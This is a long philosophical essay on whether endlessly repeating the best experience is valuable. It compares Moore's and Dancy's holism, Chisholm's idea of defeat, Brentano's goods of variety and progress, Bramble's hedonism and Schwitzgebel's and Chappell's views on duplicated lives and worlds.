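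Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, illustrates this with a man who enjoys believing that someone admires him. Suppose the pleasure is worth 5, and the other person's real attitude is worth 5 if it is admiration, 0 if indifference and −5 if loathing. The parts then add up to 10, 5 and 0. Moore can keep these values fixed and still value the three wholes at, say, 20, 3 and −10. Dancy can change the value of the pleasure itself, making it worth 5 when the admiration is real and −5 when the other person loathes him.

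Hurka shows that the two approaches can always reach the same totals, since any value that Moore adds to the whole can instead be added to the parts. He thinks the choice makes no important difference for some goods, including a well-rounded life. For others, one approach fits better. If equality is good and two people are equally happy, the extra value seems to belong to the pair, because neither person's happiness is any better for being equal to the other's. But if a woman's lifelong project finally succeeds, people usually think her years of work were worth more, not that a new value has appeared in a whole made up of her work, its result and the relation between them.

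Campbell Brown, in *Two Kinds of Holism about Values* (2007), prefers Moore's approach. He thinks that once we know the value of each thing by itself and of each larger whole, we don't need a further set of values for things considered as parts. Fletcher replies that Moore's approach is no simpler. Dancy gives one pleasure several values, but Moore has to evaluate the pleasure with admiration, the pleasure with indifference and the pleasure with loathing as separate wholes. Fletcher also thinks that Moore's approach may distort the judgements it is meant to explain. If we learn that a punished man was innocent, we seem to change our minds about that very punishment, not to start judging a different object. Fletcher concludes only that Brown has not shown Moore's approach to be better.

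Both Brown and Dancy believe that values are closely tied to reasons, and each thinks this favours his own view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Atomism/Holism about Value* takes from Brown a question that Dancy's approach faces and Moore's avoids: when someone enjoys another person's pain, why does the pleasure become bad, instead of the pain becoming worse? Moore puts the badness in the combination, so he doesn't have to choose. If an experience were replayed identically a thousand times, Dancy would have to say which replays lose their value.

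### A thousand replays

Suppose the first replay is worth 10 and each later one adds half as much as the one before, so the second adds 5, the third 2.5, and so on. The total never gets past 20, however many replays there are. The halving is only an illustration, but it shows how much the two kinds of holism can differ. On Moore's approach, every replay keeps its value of 10, so the series must have a negative value as a whole that brings the total down.

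| Number of replays | Sum of the parts | Value on the whole | Value as a whole (Moore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 | −5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19.98 | −80.02 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 | −9,980 |

With a thousand replays, the repetition is bad enough to cancel the good of about 998 of these superb experiences. Hurka argues that the best response to a deserved punishment is sombre, mixing satisfaction that justice is being done with regret at the pain, and that this is a reason to think the pain is still bad. By the same reasoning, the right response to Moore's replay future would be enormous joy mixed with almost as much horror. People don't usually react that way, and Yudkowsky complained only about what such futures lack. It is also unclear where so great an evil could be, when every listener is blissfully happy.

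A defender of Moore could say that the −9,980 only corrects the sum and isn't a real evil. Two copies of the same newspaper, each with fifty pages of news, give a household fifty pages of news. We can get that figure by subtracting fifty from a hundred, but the fifty we subtract doesn't correspond to anything in the household. Moore himself writes that the value as a whole can be expressed as a difference between the total and the sum. But in the case of punishment, he calls the +6 a positive good that arises from the combination. If that good is real, it is hard to see why the −9,980 shouldn't be a real evil.

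On Dancy's approach there is no evil to find. The first replay is worth 10, and the other 999 together are worth about 10. The future is poor because it contains hardly anything of value after the beginning, which is much closer to what people seem to mean. But the later replays feel just as good as the first. If they belong to different people, the seven-hundredth listener is having the best hour of her life, and it seems false and rather insulting to tell her that it is worth almost nothing. If all the replays happen at once, none of them comes first, so each would presumably be worth 0.02. Every new listener in a distant galaxy would then make everyone else's hour a little less valuable.

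Fletcher describes another option, from Dancy, on which a part can contribute less value to a whole than it has itself. The difference a part makes to the whole's value is its *contributory value*. The seven-hundredth hour could then be worth a full 10 while its contributory value is close to zero. This seems to fit the judgement best, because the future is poor although every hour in it is excellent. Someone deciding how to fill a galaxy has almost no reason to add another hour like the seven-hundredth, even though its listener has good reason to be glad of it.

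The idea of an organic unity does not itself explain why a good thing should contribute so little. The newspaper example offers a partial answer, because a household buys newspapers for the news, and the second copy contains none that the first did not. Atomists and holists disagree about whether the value of a future is anything like news.

### Can repetition destroy value?

The figures above are based on the assumption that a thousand replays are worth at least as much as one. People who call the replay future worthless may be making the stronger claim that a thousand replays are worth less than one. An idea from the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm helps to separate the two views.

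Chisholm distinguishes outweighing from *defeat*. On a holiday with a lovely beach and dreadful food, the food may outweigh the beach, but the beach is just as good as ever and still counts in the holiday's favour. Zimmerman explains defeat with John, who is pleased that Mary is in pain. Being pleased seems good, but the whole state seems bad. A bad part could explain this by outweighing the pleasure, but the obvious candidate, Mary's pain, may not exist, because John could be wrong about her. Chisholm concludes that the whole defeats the goodness of the pleasure. In milder cases, the whole is good but less good than the pleasure would be by itself, or it is not good at all.

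Lemos (1994), in *Chisholm's definition of organic unity*, gives exact conditions for defeat, which have the advantage of being stated without sums. Some of a part's goodness is defeated when the part is good and better than the whole, and any bad part that is worse than the whole lies inside the good part. The last condition rules out cases where something bad elsewhere, like the dreadful food, merely outweighs the good part.

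By this definition, the thousand replays in the table involve no defeat, because the whole is worth 20 and no part of it is worth more. The later replays add very little value, but they don't reduce the total. If the whole were worth 5, there would be defeat, because a single replay would be worth more than all thousand together. If Yudkowsky's word "null" means exactly zero, repetition would remove even the value of the first performance.

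A reader who dislikes the replay future can ask whether she would prefer one performance of the music followed by nothing or a thousand performances followed by nothing. If she prefers the single performance, she thinks repetition destroys value. If she is indifferent, or slightly prefers the thousand, she only thinks repetition adds little or none. The second view is easier to defend because it doesn't require her to wish that a blissfully happy listener had never existed. It still lets her rank the replay future far below a varied one.

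### Building "first" into the part

Atomists' one remaining good reply is to accept every total in the table but describe the parts differently. Instead of treating a thousand hearings of a symphony as alike, they can count a first hearing worth 10, a second worth 5, a third worth 2.5, and so on. Each kind of hearing then has a fixed value, and the values add up to the total.

Zimmerman treats malicious pleasure in a similar way. He argues that John's being pleased, described no further, is *evaluatively inadequate*, meaning that it leaves out too much to have any value. Only a fuller state, such as John's being pleased at Mary's pain, is good or bad. So the whole has no good part to be defeated. An atomist could likewise say that hearing the symphony has no value unless the state specifies whether anyone has heard it before.

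Lemos objects that being pleased seems better than being in pain when neither is described further. Hearing the symphony likewise seems better than hearing a dentist's drill, even before we know whether either has happened before. Zimmerman answers that we prefer the bare pleasure only for the sake of the fuller states it could belong to. Lemos returns to the charge of evaluative inadequacy in *A Defense of Organic Unities*, where he sides with Moore. Zimmerman suspects that his methods would also account for the supposed value of variation, but he doesn't work out the case and leaves open whether organic unities exist.

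A more direct approach would be to count the sameness of the replays as another part, worth −9,980. Zimmerman quotes an objection from W. D. Ross, an Oxford philosopher who accepted organic unities, that the presence of several elements in a certain relation is not a further element. Zimmerman finds this less clear for states than for objects. But even if the sameness can be counted as a part, doing so brings back the great evil that made Moore's figures hard to believe.

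Redescribing the parts as first and second hearings avoids that evil but creates other problems. Atomism was attractive because it let us value a part by looking only at that part. But a first and a second hearing can match in every detail, so we have to look at the rest of history to tell which is which. Moore's isolation test can't distinguish them either, because a hearing that existed all alone would always be the first. The atomist also still has to decide whether a performance with one wrong note is a second hearing of the same thing or the first hearing of something new. This is the problem of grain again, which atomists seemed to have escaped by ignoring how alike the parts are.

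The redescription may also succeed too easily. In *The Significance of Value Additivity*, Brown (2020) argues that when the parts are propositions, such as that a certain person is happy, almost any set of values for the wholes is compatible with addition, as long as we choose the parts' values to fit and count nothing twice. He concludes that the claim that values add is important only when the parts are "complete", or able to exist on their own. A bicycle pedal is complete because it can exist without a bicycle, but redness is not, because nothing can be red without being some particular shade of red.

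One performance of the symphony is complete in Brown's sense because it could be all that ever happens. A hearing described as the second is not complete, because there must also be a first. When atomists switch from performances to first and second hearings, they keep the claim that the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole, but they do so by applying it to parts for which it rules out very little.

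Zimmerman doubts that much depends on whether we accept Moore's principle, since its supporters and critics usually agree about the value of the wholes. An atomist who redescribes the parts thinks as poorly of the replay future as any holist does, but one who counts every performance at its full value disagrees with the holists and thinks that future excellent.

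## Variety as a good within one life

The German philosopher Franz Brentano held that combining two different goods is better than combining two of the same kind. He also held that a process that goes from worse to better is preferable to its reverse, even if both contain the same goods. Philosophers call the added good of variation *bonum variationis* and the added good of progress *bonum progressionis*.

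Brentano (1838–1917), a former Catholic priest, taught in Vienna and published little. Kriegel's *Franz Brentano* recounts that Brentano's students edited his papers liberally after his death, and that the volume on moral philosophy didn't appear until 1952. English-speaking philosophers know the two principles mostly from *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986) by Chisholm, who distinguished defeat from outweighing.

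### Two paintings, or a painting and some music

Carlson (2016), in *Organiska helheter och kontextualism om finalt värde*, reports Chisholm's example of the value of variation. Suppose that looking at a painting is better than listening to a piece of music. It can still be better to look at the painting and hear the music than to look at two paintings that are exactly alike. If looking at the painting is worth 10 and hearing the music is worth 8, adding the values wrongly ranks the two paintings, at 20, above the painting and the music, at 18. The same problem arises on a larger scale when addition ranks the replay future above a more varied one.

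Carlson describes the pattern without any numbers. Write *a* ≻ *b* for "*a* is better than *b*", and *a* ○ *c* for *a* and *c* together. Ordinary measurement obeys a rule called *monotonicity*:

*a* ≻ *b* if and only if *a* ○ *c* ≻ *b* ○ *c*

If one plank is longer than another, it will still be longer after you add an identical piece to each. Value doesn't always follow this rule. In Chisholm's example, a painting (*a*) is better than a piece of music (*b*), but the music and a duplicate of the painting (*c*) are better together than the painting and its duplicate. Similarly, a spoon is more useful than a knife at breakfast, but a spoon and a knife are more useful than two spoons.

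Carlson argues that it makes sense to add values only where monotonicity holds. He therefore thinks Moore was wrong to define organic unities by comparing a whole's value with the sum of its parts' values, and suggests we might define them as wholes that violate monotonicity. This would help anyone who dislikes the replay future but can't believe that a thousand blissful hours contain an evil of −9,980. If the sum is meaningless, we can't calculate such a figure, but we can still say the mixture is better.

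Nobody thinks that the knife and spoon in the breakfast case are good in themselves, so a preference that breaks monotonicity may only reflect what things are useful for. Brentano therefore needed some other reason to think that variety is good for its own sake.

### Correct preference

Brentano looked for that reason in emotion. Dewalque (2019) explains in *Brentano's Case for Optimism* that Brentano called a thing good in itself if it is correct to love it, and one thing better than another if it is correct to prefer it. Brentano thought people can sometimes feel that their attitude is the only fitting one, much as they can see that a judgement is evidently true.

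Brentano imagined creatures whose likes are the reverse of ours to show how fitting attitudes differ from mere tastes. We would not object if they enjoyed smells that disgust us, but if they loved error and despised knowledge, something would seem to have gone wrong with them. He concluded that knowledge is good in itself, and he used the same test for pleasure.

Yudkowsky's mind without boredom could be another such creature. The test is whether its liking for sameness is more like an odd taste in smells or more like a love of error. Readers will probably disagree, and some may find a cheesecake lover eccentric but a mind that replays one friendship forever perverse. Even if nearly everyone found the mind perverse, that might be evidence about human feelings rather than about value. Brentano thought a feeling of correctness was more than a widespread feeling, but people who lack it will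 want to know how he could tell.

Variety also fits awkwardly with another of Brentano's views. Dewalque reports that Brentano accepted additivism, which he called the principle of summation, and used it to explain how a good God could have made a world with evil in it. He argued that we should judge the world over all of time, as a creation that continues without limit and eventually passes every finite degree of perfection. A replay future, though pleasant, is very different because it never gets better. But summation would not let Brentano prefer the painting and the music to the two paintings unless he counted the variety itself as one of the parts.

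In the 1930s Georg Katkov, a younger philosopher of Brentano's school, rejected summation. He denied that goodness in one being can make up for another being whose existence is bad overall, and he concluded that the principle of progress holds only within one individual's existence. Suppose a miserable woman dies and a happy woman is born. The world's total may have risen, but nobody's life has improved. If Katkov was right, the complaint that the replay future makes no progress would apply only to the version with a single listener, and not to the version in which a billion separate people each hear the music once.

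### Lemos's case against adding up

Noah Lemos, who defended organic unities against Zimmerman, turned to variety in *Summation, Variety, and Indeterminate Value* (2010). He criticises theories on which the value of a life is a sum. Fred Feldman's version adds up the values of basic states, such as Jones's being pleased to degree 5 at a certain time. On this view, if Jones is later pleased to degree 7, and nothing else happens to him, his life is worth 12.

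One of Lemos's objections is that some goods have an indeterminate value, so they can't be added up. His other objection is about variety. Two people may live for the same number of days, each day as good as every other, though one does different things and the other does exactly the same thing every day. A sum makes the two lives equal, but Heathwood cites Chisholm and Lemos for the view that the varied life is better.

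This pair of lives is a cleaner test of whether someone values variety within a life than the replay future is. When we compare a superb repeated experience with a mixture of slightly worse ones, we have to decide how much quality to give up for variety. Here we lose no quality by choosing the varied life, so anyone who cares even a little about variety should prefer it.

Lemos also argues that anyone who accepts plausible views about variety must reject certain forms of argument about which states have intrinsic value. Philosophers often conclude that knowledge is good in itself because, of two equally pleasant lives, the one that also contains knowledge seems better. But if variety counts, the knowledge may have improved that life partly by being different from everything else in it, so the comparison doesn't show how good knowledge is alone. Similarly, one more hearing of a symphony may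 add nothing to the life of a woman who has heard it a thousand times, but it doesn't follow that hearing the symphony is worth nothing.

### The shape of a life

Brentano's other principle has a better-known modern counterpart. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the American philosopher J. David Velleman compares two lives. One begins with a deprived childhood and a troubled youth but, after many setbacks, ends in success and a peaceful retirement. The other begins with a blissful childhood and early triumphs, followed by a disastrous middle age and a miserable old age. Most people think the first life is better, even if the good and bad moments in each add up to the same total.

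Velleman thinks that how the events in a life are related, as in a story, matters too, and not only the direction of the curve. Suppose a couple have ten unhappy years. In one version they learn from their troubles and build a strong marriage on them. In another they divorce, and each finds equal happiness with someone else. The bad years led to something in the first version but were wasted in the second. So what a year contributes to a life can depend on what happens long afterwards.

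The preference for a rising life also has more ordinary explanations. Ice cream tastes better after Brussels sprouts than before them, and someone who remembers better days may find present drudgery harder to bear. Chappell allows for these contrast effects, but thinks we may still prefer the upward trend when every moment feels the same in either order. Heathwood reports that Feldman treats upward trends as critics treat variety, and suggests that their usefulness may be enough to explain away our intuitions.

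Chappell also discusses an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues. Volunteers held a hand in very cold water for 60 seconds. In another trial they did the same, then kept the hand in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasantly cold. When they had to repeat one of the trials, most chose the longer one. Kahneman and his colleagues consider this an error, because the longer trial contains all the pain of the shorter one plus more. Chappell is inclined to believe the volunteers' reports that the longer trial was less unpleasant overall. But the volunteers may have remembered the end more clearly than the beginning, and he concedes that the experiment doesn't settle the matter.

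A gamble gives Chappell a stronger reason to doubt that good years simply add up. A 25-year-old can either live to 75 for certain, or take an even chance of living to 125 or dying at once. Both options offer an average of 50 more years. Chappell thinks she should take the certain 50, not only out of caution but because the second 50 years would matter less to her life than the first. But extra time doesn't always matter less. Someone with one year to live might reasonably risk immediate death for less than a one-in-twenty chance of twenty years, because twenty years are enough to raise a family. The value of additional time depends on what it makes possible, and the replay future, despite its enormous length, makes nothing possible that wasn't possible in the first hour.

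If repeating one best experience forever is bad, that could be because it lacks variety, development, or both. Nothing changes from one replay to the next, and nothing builds on what came before. But there may be plenty of development within each replay, since a symphony can build to a climax. If the loop is a whole eighty-year life, it can have the best possible shape by Velleman's standards. If the subject also forgets each loop, then each is in effect a separate life with an excellent story, and Velleman's view gives us no reason to object.

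To see whether the lack of variety or the lack of progress matters more, we can imagine a life with variety but no progress. A woman who never grows old moves to a new city every year, takes up a new trade and makes new friends, and each year is as good as the last. No year builds on another, so we could shuffle them without losing anything. Her life seems rootless, and it would surely be better if some of the friendships lasted, but hardly anyone would call it nearly worthless. So a lack of progress can't be the only thing wrong with the replay future.

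Progress without variety is harder to imagine. A man who listens to one symphony forever might get better at hearing it. In the second year he notices what the oboe is doing, and in the tenth he gets a joke in the harmony. But then his experiences differ from one another, so his life is varied after all. To keep variety out, the improvement has to consist of the very same pleasure becoming stronger. Suppose that over six equal stretches of time it is worth

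5, 7, 9, 11, 13 and 15,

which makes 60, the same as six stretches at 10. Brentano's principle ranks this life above its reverse, though it doesn't tell us whether a rising life beats a level one. Perhaps it does, but a man who enjoys one unchanging thing more and more still seems to be doing the same thing over and over. If that is right, the missing variety does more of the damage. Development may still matter a great deal in ordinary life, where the kinds worth having, such as a deepening friendship, nearly always bring new experiences with them. People who say that the replay future "goes nowhere" may be objecting to both at once.

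### Porky, and pleasures that add nothing

Hedonists normally have to call the replay future excellent because it contains so much pleasure. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) defends a version of hedonism that allows it to be poor. Well-being is how good a life is for the person living it, and he thinks only well-being over a whole lifetime matters in itself. He defines hedonism as the view that two beings who felt the same pleasures and pains must be equally well off. This definition doesn't require adding up the pleasures.

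Bramble wants to answer the old objection that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. Feldman illustrated it with a man called Porky, who spends all his time in a pigsty having sex with the pigs and enjoys it enormously. He has no human friends, interesting knowledge or other pleasures, but he also has no pain and never gets injured, ill, lonely or bored. Hedonism seems to imply that Porky is doing very well. Most people think that he isn't, compared with an ordinary human being, and that more years in the pigsty wouldn't help. Heathwood, himself a hedonist, accepts that Porky is well off and suggests that people confuse his well-being with his lack of dignity, virtue or achievement, but Bramble finds this too hard to accept.

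Bramble offers two explanations of his own. One is that bodily pleasures are less pleasurable than they seem. They come on suddenly and have a definite place in the body, so they are hard to miss. The pleasures of love, learning and art build up slowly and absorb our attention, so we may notice only part of them. People can have feelings without being aware of them. Bramble quotes the philosopher Daniel Haybron's example of someone who gets a headache from a whining refrigerator but notices the noise only when it stops. This explanation may apply to Porky's pleasures, but it doesn't apply to the replay future, where the repeated experience is by stipulation as good as any.

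Bramble's other explanation does apply there. He holds that *purely repeated pleasures*, those that introduce no new quality of pleasure into a person's life, add nothing in themselves to her lifetime well-being. Bodily pleasures soon become purely repeated. Love and learning keep producing new qualities of pleasure, because no two friends are alike and learning algebra feels nothing like learning to ride a bicycle. Heathwood objected in correspondence that we could send Porky to new farms with new scenery, and eventually supply other animals, drugs and bondage equipment. Bramble doubts that this would add many new pleasures, because Porky doesn't love the pigs, care about the scenery or learn anything, so most of the changes would be new sources of the same pleasure.

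This gives Bramble a partial answer to the problem of grain. The felt quality of the pleasure has to differ, so a game level with recoloured pixels counts as new only if the new shade is enjoyable in a new way.

Suppose there are three kinds of pleasure, worth 10, 8 and 6 when they first occur. A hedonist who adds up pleasures would value a life with a thousand of the best kind at 10,000 and a life with one of each kind at 24. On Bramble's view, the thousand pleasures are worth only 10, so the life with one of each is better. The listener in the replay future gains only from the first performance. Wiping his memory makes no difference, because a pleasure must be new to his life to count, and a repeat isn't, even if it seems new to him.

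Bramble considers the obvious objection to this severe doctrine, which is that it seems absurd for pleasures to be worth nothing because they have happened before. Mary enjoys a cup of coffee every morning, and presumably it feels the same each time. Bramble might pass a gardenia, his favourite flower, whose scent he has enjoyed a hundred times, and feel glad to be alive.

He answers that many of these pleasures are not pure repeats. Mary's palate may be getting finer, or she may be drinking the same coffee in a new café, or with old friends who have something new to talk about. A pleasure that is a pure repeat can still be useful, because it can relax her or cheer her up and keep her going until something new comes along. He calls such pleasures "a sort of oil for our joints" and says we mistake their usefulness for intrinsic value. Neither answer applies to the replay future, which by stipulation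 contains nothing new, so there is nothing new for the listener to be kept going for.

The appeal to new cafés may weaken Bramble's case against Porky. If new surroundings can renew Mary's pleasure in coffee, perhaps a new farm can renew Porky's pleasures too. Bramble can reply that Mary, unlike Porky, takes an interest in her surroundings. But he also draws on Schwitzgebel's work on introspection to argue that people are bad at telling what their own experiences are like. If so, it is hard to be confident about how many new pleasures either of them has.

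Bramble also faces the objection that a hedonist can't consistently discount repeated pleasures. According to the critic, a hedonist must hold that each pleasure adds to a life in proportion to how pleasurable it is, and anyone who denies this is relying on some other value. Bramble replies that hedonists are committed only to the *experience requirement*, on which nothing can benefit or harm a person unless it affects what her experiences are like. His discount for repetition meets this requirement, since he claims only that some additional experiences leave her no better off, not that her well-being can change while her experiences stay the same.

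Bramble never appeals to what Porky, or anyone else, wants. The experience requirement rules out the idea that getting what we want is good for us in itself. Van Gogh badly wanted people to appreciate his paintings, and after his death they did, but Bramble thinks this didn't make Van Gogh's life any less unfortunate. He also rejects the theory that a feeling counts as a pleasure because the person having it wants it. So on his view, even if Porky wanted only more of the same, the repeats would add nothing to his well-being. A defender of the preference explanation can reply that Bramble's evidence is his readers' reaction to Porky, which may show only what they would want for themselves.

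Bramble's view has other problems. It implies that a painless death tonight would take nothing worth having for its own sake from a contented old man who has already felt every kind of pleasure still open to him. It also implies that someone who felt the full range of pleasures in one year would be as well off as someone who enjoyed the same range for a century. Timmerman and Pereira object that, by the same reasoning, repeated pains should add nothing either.

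A milder rule, such as one on which each repeat adds half as much value as the one before, would avoid the worst of this. The old man would still lose a little by dying, and Porky's life would still never get very good however long he lived. The judgement that more years in the pigsty would not make Porky well off supports only a rule of this kind, and doesn't show that the hundredth gardenia is worth nothing.

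Chappell suggests, more radically, that perhaps we should measure how long an experience lasts by the richness of what it contains. He imagines one machine that gives a person pleasant experiences for 100 years, and another that gives her a single day of pleasure and then implants the belief that it lasted 100 years. The second machine clearly provides less, and Chappell suggests this is because the belief contains so little detail, while the century is full of it. By his measure, a century spent on one unvarying moment might last barely longer than the moment itself. The repeats would then add little because they contained hardly any extra pleasure, not because that pleasure was worthless.

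Chappell calls the idea speculative, and it applies most easily to stretches of experience that blur together. It applies less easily to a symphony that ends and begins again, since each performance seems as rich as the last. To discount the second performance, he would have to hold that an hour of detailed experience adds no experience if it matches an earlier hour.

### Would anyone choose it?

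In Forethought's draft, MacAskill asks the reader to choose between two extraordinarily long lives. One repeats the best possible experience endlessly, and the other contains many different experiences, all of them wonderful. He thinks most people would clearly choose the second life, even with boredom ruled out, and concludes that we have an intrinsic preference for variety.

Bramble reaches a similar verdict from the quality of the pleasures. MacAskill's argument starts from what people want, so a defender of the preference explanation can easily accept it. But it is not obvious whose wishes should decide, since the people making the choice are used to variety and like it, while the person living the replayed life might be delighted at every moment to go on.

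Chappell discusses a similar conflict in the cold-water experiment. At any moment the volunteers would presumably have liked the pain to stop, yet looking back they preferred the longer trial. He gives more authority to a considered view of the whole than to the wishes of the moment, as anyone who believes in self-control must. By that standard, the judgment of the person choosing between the two lives has more authority than that of the delighted listener. But the listener could also consider his life as a whole, and the example doesn't guarantee that he would regret it.

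Stipulating that the person never gets bored may be a bigger assumption than it looks. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the British philosopher Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek. An elixir has kept her at the age of 42 for three hundred years, and she has become bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She finally refuses to take any more of it and dies. Williams thinks this would happen to anyone. If Elina's character stays the same, sooner or later everything that could happen to her and mean something to her will already have happened. If her character changes enough to make life fresh again, it is unclear why she should look forward to that life now, since the person enjoying it would be so unlike her.

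Williams also thought that boredom can work almost like a sense, by which a person perceives how poor her relation to the world has become. Someone who isn't bored may not be noticing enough. If that is right, removing the boredom from the replay future would leave the listener's relation to the world just as poor and stop him from perceiving it. Bramble similarly suspects, though he admits this is pure speculation, that we tire of familiar things partly because we sense that they have few new pleasures left to give. But the listener in the replay future may be noticing every detail of the music. He fails to notice only that it has happened before, and whether that makes his life poorer is the point in dispute.

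The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied to Williams in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994). He agrees that some pleasures are "self-exhausting". A woman might climb a mountain to prove to herself that she can overcome her fear of heights, and once she has proved it she has no reason to climb it again. But he argues that other pleasures are repeatable, such as sex, good food and wine, beautiful music, great art, prayer and meditation. If enough time passes between occasions, people want these things again and enjoy them as much as before. Fischer sees no reason why an endless life with a good mixture of them should be tedious.

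Repeatable pleasures are a problem for Bramble. Someone who hears a favourite quartet again after a year seems to get something worth having for its own sake, even if the experience feels just as it did last time and leads to nothing new. Anyone who agrees should think repeats are worth something, at least when there are few of them.

They offer less support to the replay future. Fischer is answering a worry about boredom, which the example rules out, and he relies on a mixture of pleasures with time between them. Suppose someone rotates forever through a thousand of the finest repeatable pleasures. On Fischer's view her life may stay enjoyable forever, while on Bramble's it stops getting better for her after the first round. Brentano's principle favours the thousand pleasures over any one of them repeated, but it doesn't settle whether a second round adds anything. Most people would probably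 choose the rotation over the single replay without hesitation, but far fewer would be sure that the billionth round is worth as much as the first.

MacAskill uses the choice between the two lives to reach a conclusion about whole populations. He draws on an idea he traces to C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare, that we can judge a world impartially by imagining that we will live through every life in it. Living through a billion identical lives would mean repeating the same life, so anyone who would refuse to relive one experience forever has some reason to prefer a world of different people to a world of copies. But the argument treats many people's lives as one person's, a step Katkov refused to take when he confined the good of progress to a single individual.

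## Copies, repeated worlds, and how much each repetition adds

Someone who would refuse to relive one experience forever might see nothing wrong with a billion people each having it once. We can also ask what extra copies are worth when a whole world is repeated, rather than an individual life. Schwitzgebel imagines a universe that begins with a Big Bang, runs its course and collapses in a Big Crunch. In one version nothing happens afterwards. In another the same history happens once more, down to each person's thoughts, and in a third it repeats forever. He takes the idea from Friedrich Nietzsche, who asked his readers how they would feel if a demon told them they would have to live the same life again and again, with nothing new in it.

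### Four views of a second run

Schwitzgebel sets out four simple views. Under Equal Value, the second run leaves the total value unchanged. Under Linear Value, it adds as much as the first. Under Diminishing Returns, it adds something, but less than the first. Under Loss of Value, the two runs together are worse than one alone. In the table, the first run is worth 10. Diminishing Returns covers many rules, and the table shows two of them.

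| View | Two runs | A billion runs | Endless runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Value | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Linear Value | 20 | 10 billion | infinite |
| Diminishing Returns, each run adding half as much as the last | 15 | almost 20 | 20 |
| Diminishing Returns, run number *n* adding 10/*n* | 15 | about 213 | infinite |
| Loss of Value | less than 10 | lower still | perhaps infinitely bad |

Under the rule that the *n*th run adds 10/*n*, the third run adds 3.33 and the fourth 2.5. The total has no upper limit, but it grows so slowly that a billion runs are worth only about 21 times as much as one. An endlessly repeating universe can therefore have infinite value even though each new run eventually adds almost nothing.

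Only Linear Value clearly conflicts with the judgement that the replay future is nearly worthless. Equal Value fits that judgement, and so does Diminishing Returns if the returns fall quickly. Loss of Value goes further than the judgement requires.

### What the goldfish would lose

Schwitzgebel argues against Equal Value and Loss of Value with his forgetful goldfish. Suppose somebody stops the fish halfway round and explains that all of this has happened before. Schwitzgebel thinks the fish would still want to go on and see what was around the next bend, and that stopping it would harm and disappoint it, however many laps it had already swum. He concludes that another run of the universe would add value too.

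He grants that the first lap may be special, and that later laps may make it slightly less so. As long as stopping the fish does more harm than this loss, he thinks Diminishing Returns is the right view. If the value of each new repetition also never shrinks towards zero, endless repetition is infinitely good. But the fish example gives us no reason to accept this extra assumption, since the fish would protest just as much if its next lap improved the universe by only a millionth as much as the first one did.

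The argument is strongest when it is about what is good for the fish. Bramble has to say that the later laps add nothing to the fish's lifetime well-being, and the example makes that hard to believe. But the harm depends on there being a fish in the pool that wants to carry on. If a universe ends in a Big Crunch and no second one follows, nobody is in that position. A closer comparison would be a fish that dies peacefully at the end of a lap, after which its owner decides whether to put an exact copy in the pool. She may have a reason to add the copy, because it would enjoy its swim, but no fish is disappointed if she decides not to.

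To get from what is good for the fish to what improves the world, we need another premise, such as that a world always gets better when we add something good for somebody and bad for nobody. Atomists accept this, but holists don't have to. Chappell points out that laughter is good in itself but not at a funeral, and he thinks adding good lives to a world could similarly make it no better, or even worse. So the later laps could be worth a great deal to the fish but add almost nothing to the value of the world.

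### The last Stradivarius

Some people feel that a thing is precious if it happens only once. Schwitzgebel observes that one *Mona Lisa* is extremely valuable, but if there were a billion, presumably none would be worth much. He wonders whether this is only market thinking, a habit of valuing things by what we would pay for them when they are scarce. Water is cheap where it is plentiful, but it quenches thirst as well there as it does in a desert.

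Bradford's *Uniqueness, Intrinsic Value, and Reasons* gives a more systematic argument. Several philosophers have thought that being unique or rare adds to a thing's intrinsic value, and they often use the example of a rare misprinted stamp. Bradford combines this with the common view that we always have some reason to bring about more intrinsic value. Together, these views imply that we have some reason to destroy all but one of the 650 or so surviving Stradivarius violins, because the last one would then be unique. Bradford thinks we have no reason at all to do this.

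People would go to far greater lengths to protect the last Stradivarius than to protect any one of 650. The reply that uniqueness adds only a tiny amount of value, easily outweighed by the loss of the other violins, can't explain this. Bradford's explanation is that these violins are good partly because of their history, which no new violin can share. She calls this kind of value *irreplaceable*. As the number of surviving violins falls, the reason to protect each one gets stronger, but the amount of value in each stays the same. She says well-being is different because pleasure tomorrow can fully make up for pleasure we miss today.

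If Bradford is right, an hour of music doesn't become less valuable because someone in a distant galaxy has an identical hour. Loss of Value would also give a god who found two identical happy worlds a reason to destroy one of them, an ugly consequence much like the one about the violins.

Her argument counts less against holism. She says she is discussing how much value things have, not how that value is distributed, and holists object to the distribution in the replay future. A billion concerts could each keep their full value and still make up a poor universe. McGinn, by contrast, suggests in *The Value of a Life* that it seems natural to locate a life's value inside that life only because we assume the person has no duplicate.

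### Ninety-five copies and five others

Chappell proposes a *diversity principle*: "Multiple evaluands count for less the less distinct they are." An evaluand is anything we evaluate, such as a life or an experience. He leaves open exactly which differences count, but thinks differences in people's goals and ways of life matter more than those in their hair colour or location.

One of his arguments comes from Nietzsche's demon. If duplicates counted in full, it would matter enormously whether the universe repeats itself. He thinks people who doubt that repetition would matter so much must be discounting the duplicates. But they might be indifferent because nobody can do anything about cosmic repetition, or because people have trouble feeling the difference between large numbers.

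In Chappell's other case, you are a digital person, a conscious mind that consists of a running program, and you are about to become a hundred copies. Ninety-five of them will have exactly the same future, and the other five will each have a different one. You can improve either the future the ninety-five share or the futures of the other five. Chappell says that if you would rather improve the five, you are strongly committed to the diversity principle.

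If the improvement is worth 1 to each copy that gets it, simple addition favours the shared future by 95 to 5. To prefer the other five, you must think the ninety-five identical improvements together count for less than 5. They add up to just under 2 if each counts for half as much as the one before, and to 1 if duplicates count only once.

Chappell doesn't think the answer is obvious. One difficulty is that the case mixes the value of copies with a question about chances. Someone about to be copied might wonder which of the hundred she will be. If she thinks she has a 95 per cent chance of getting the shared future, she has an ordinary selfish reason to improve it, however much she values variety.

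Chappell also considers a compromise on which proportions matter but absolute numbers don't. The future that takes up 95 per cent of the copies then deserves more concern than the others, but it makes no difference whether there are 100 copies in total or 1,000. In the replay future, a single experience takes up 100 per cent however often it occurs. On this view, if nothing else happens, a billion performances of the music are worth no more than one, which is Equal Value again.

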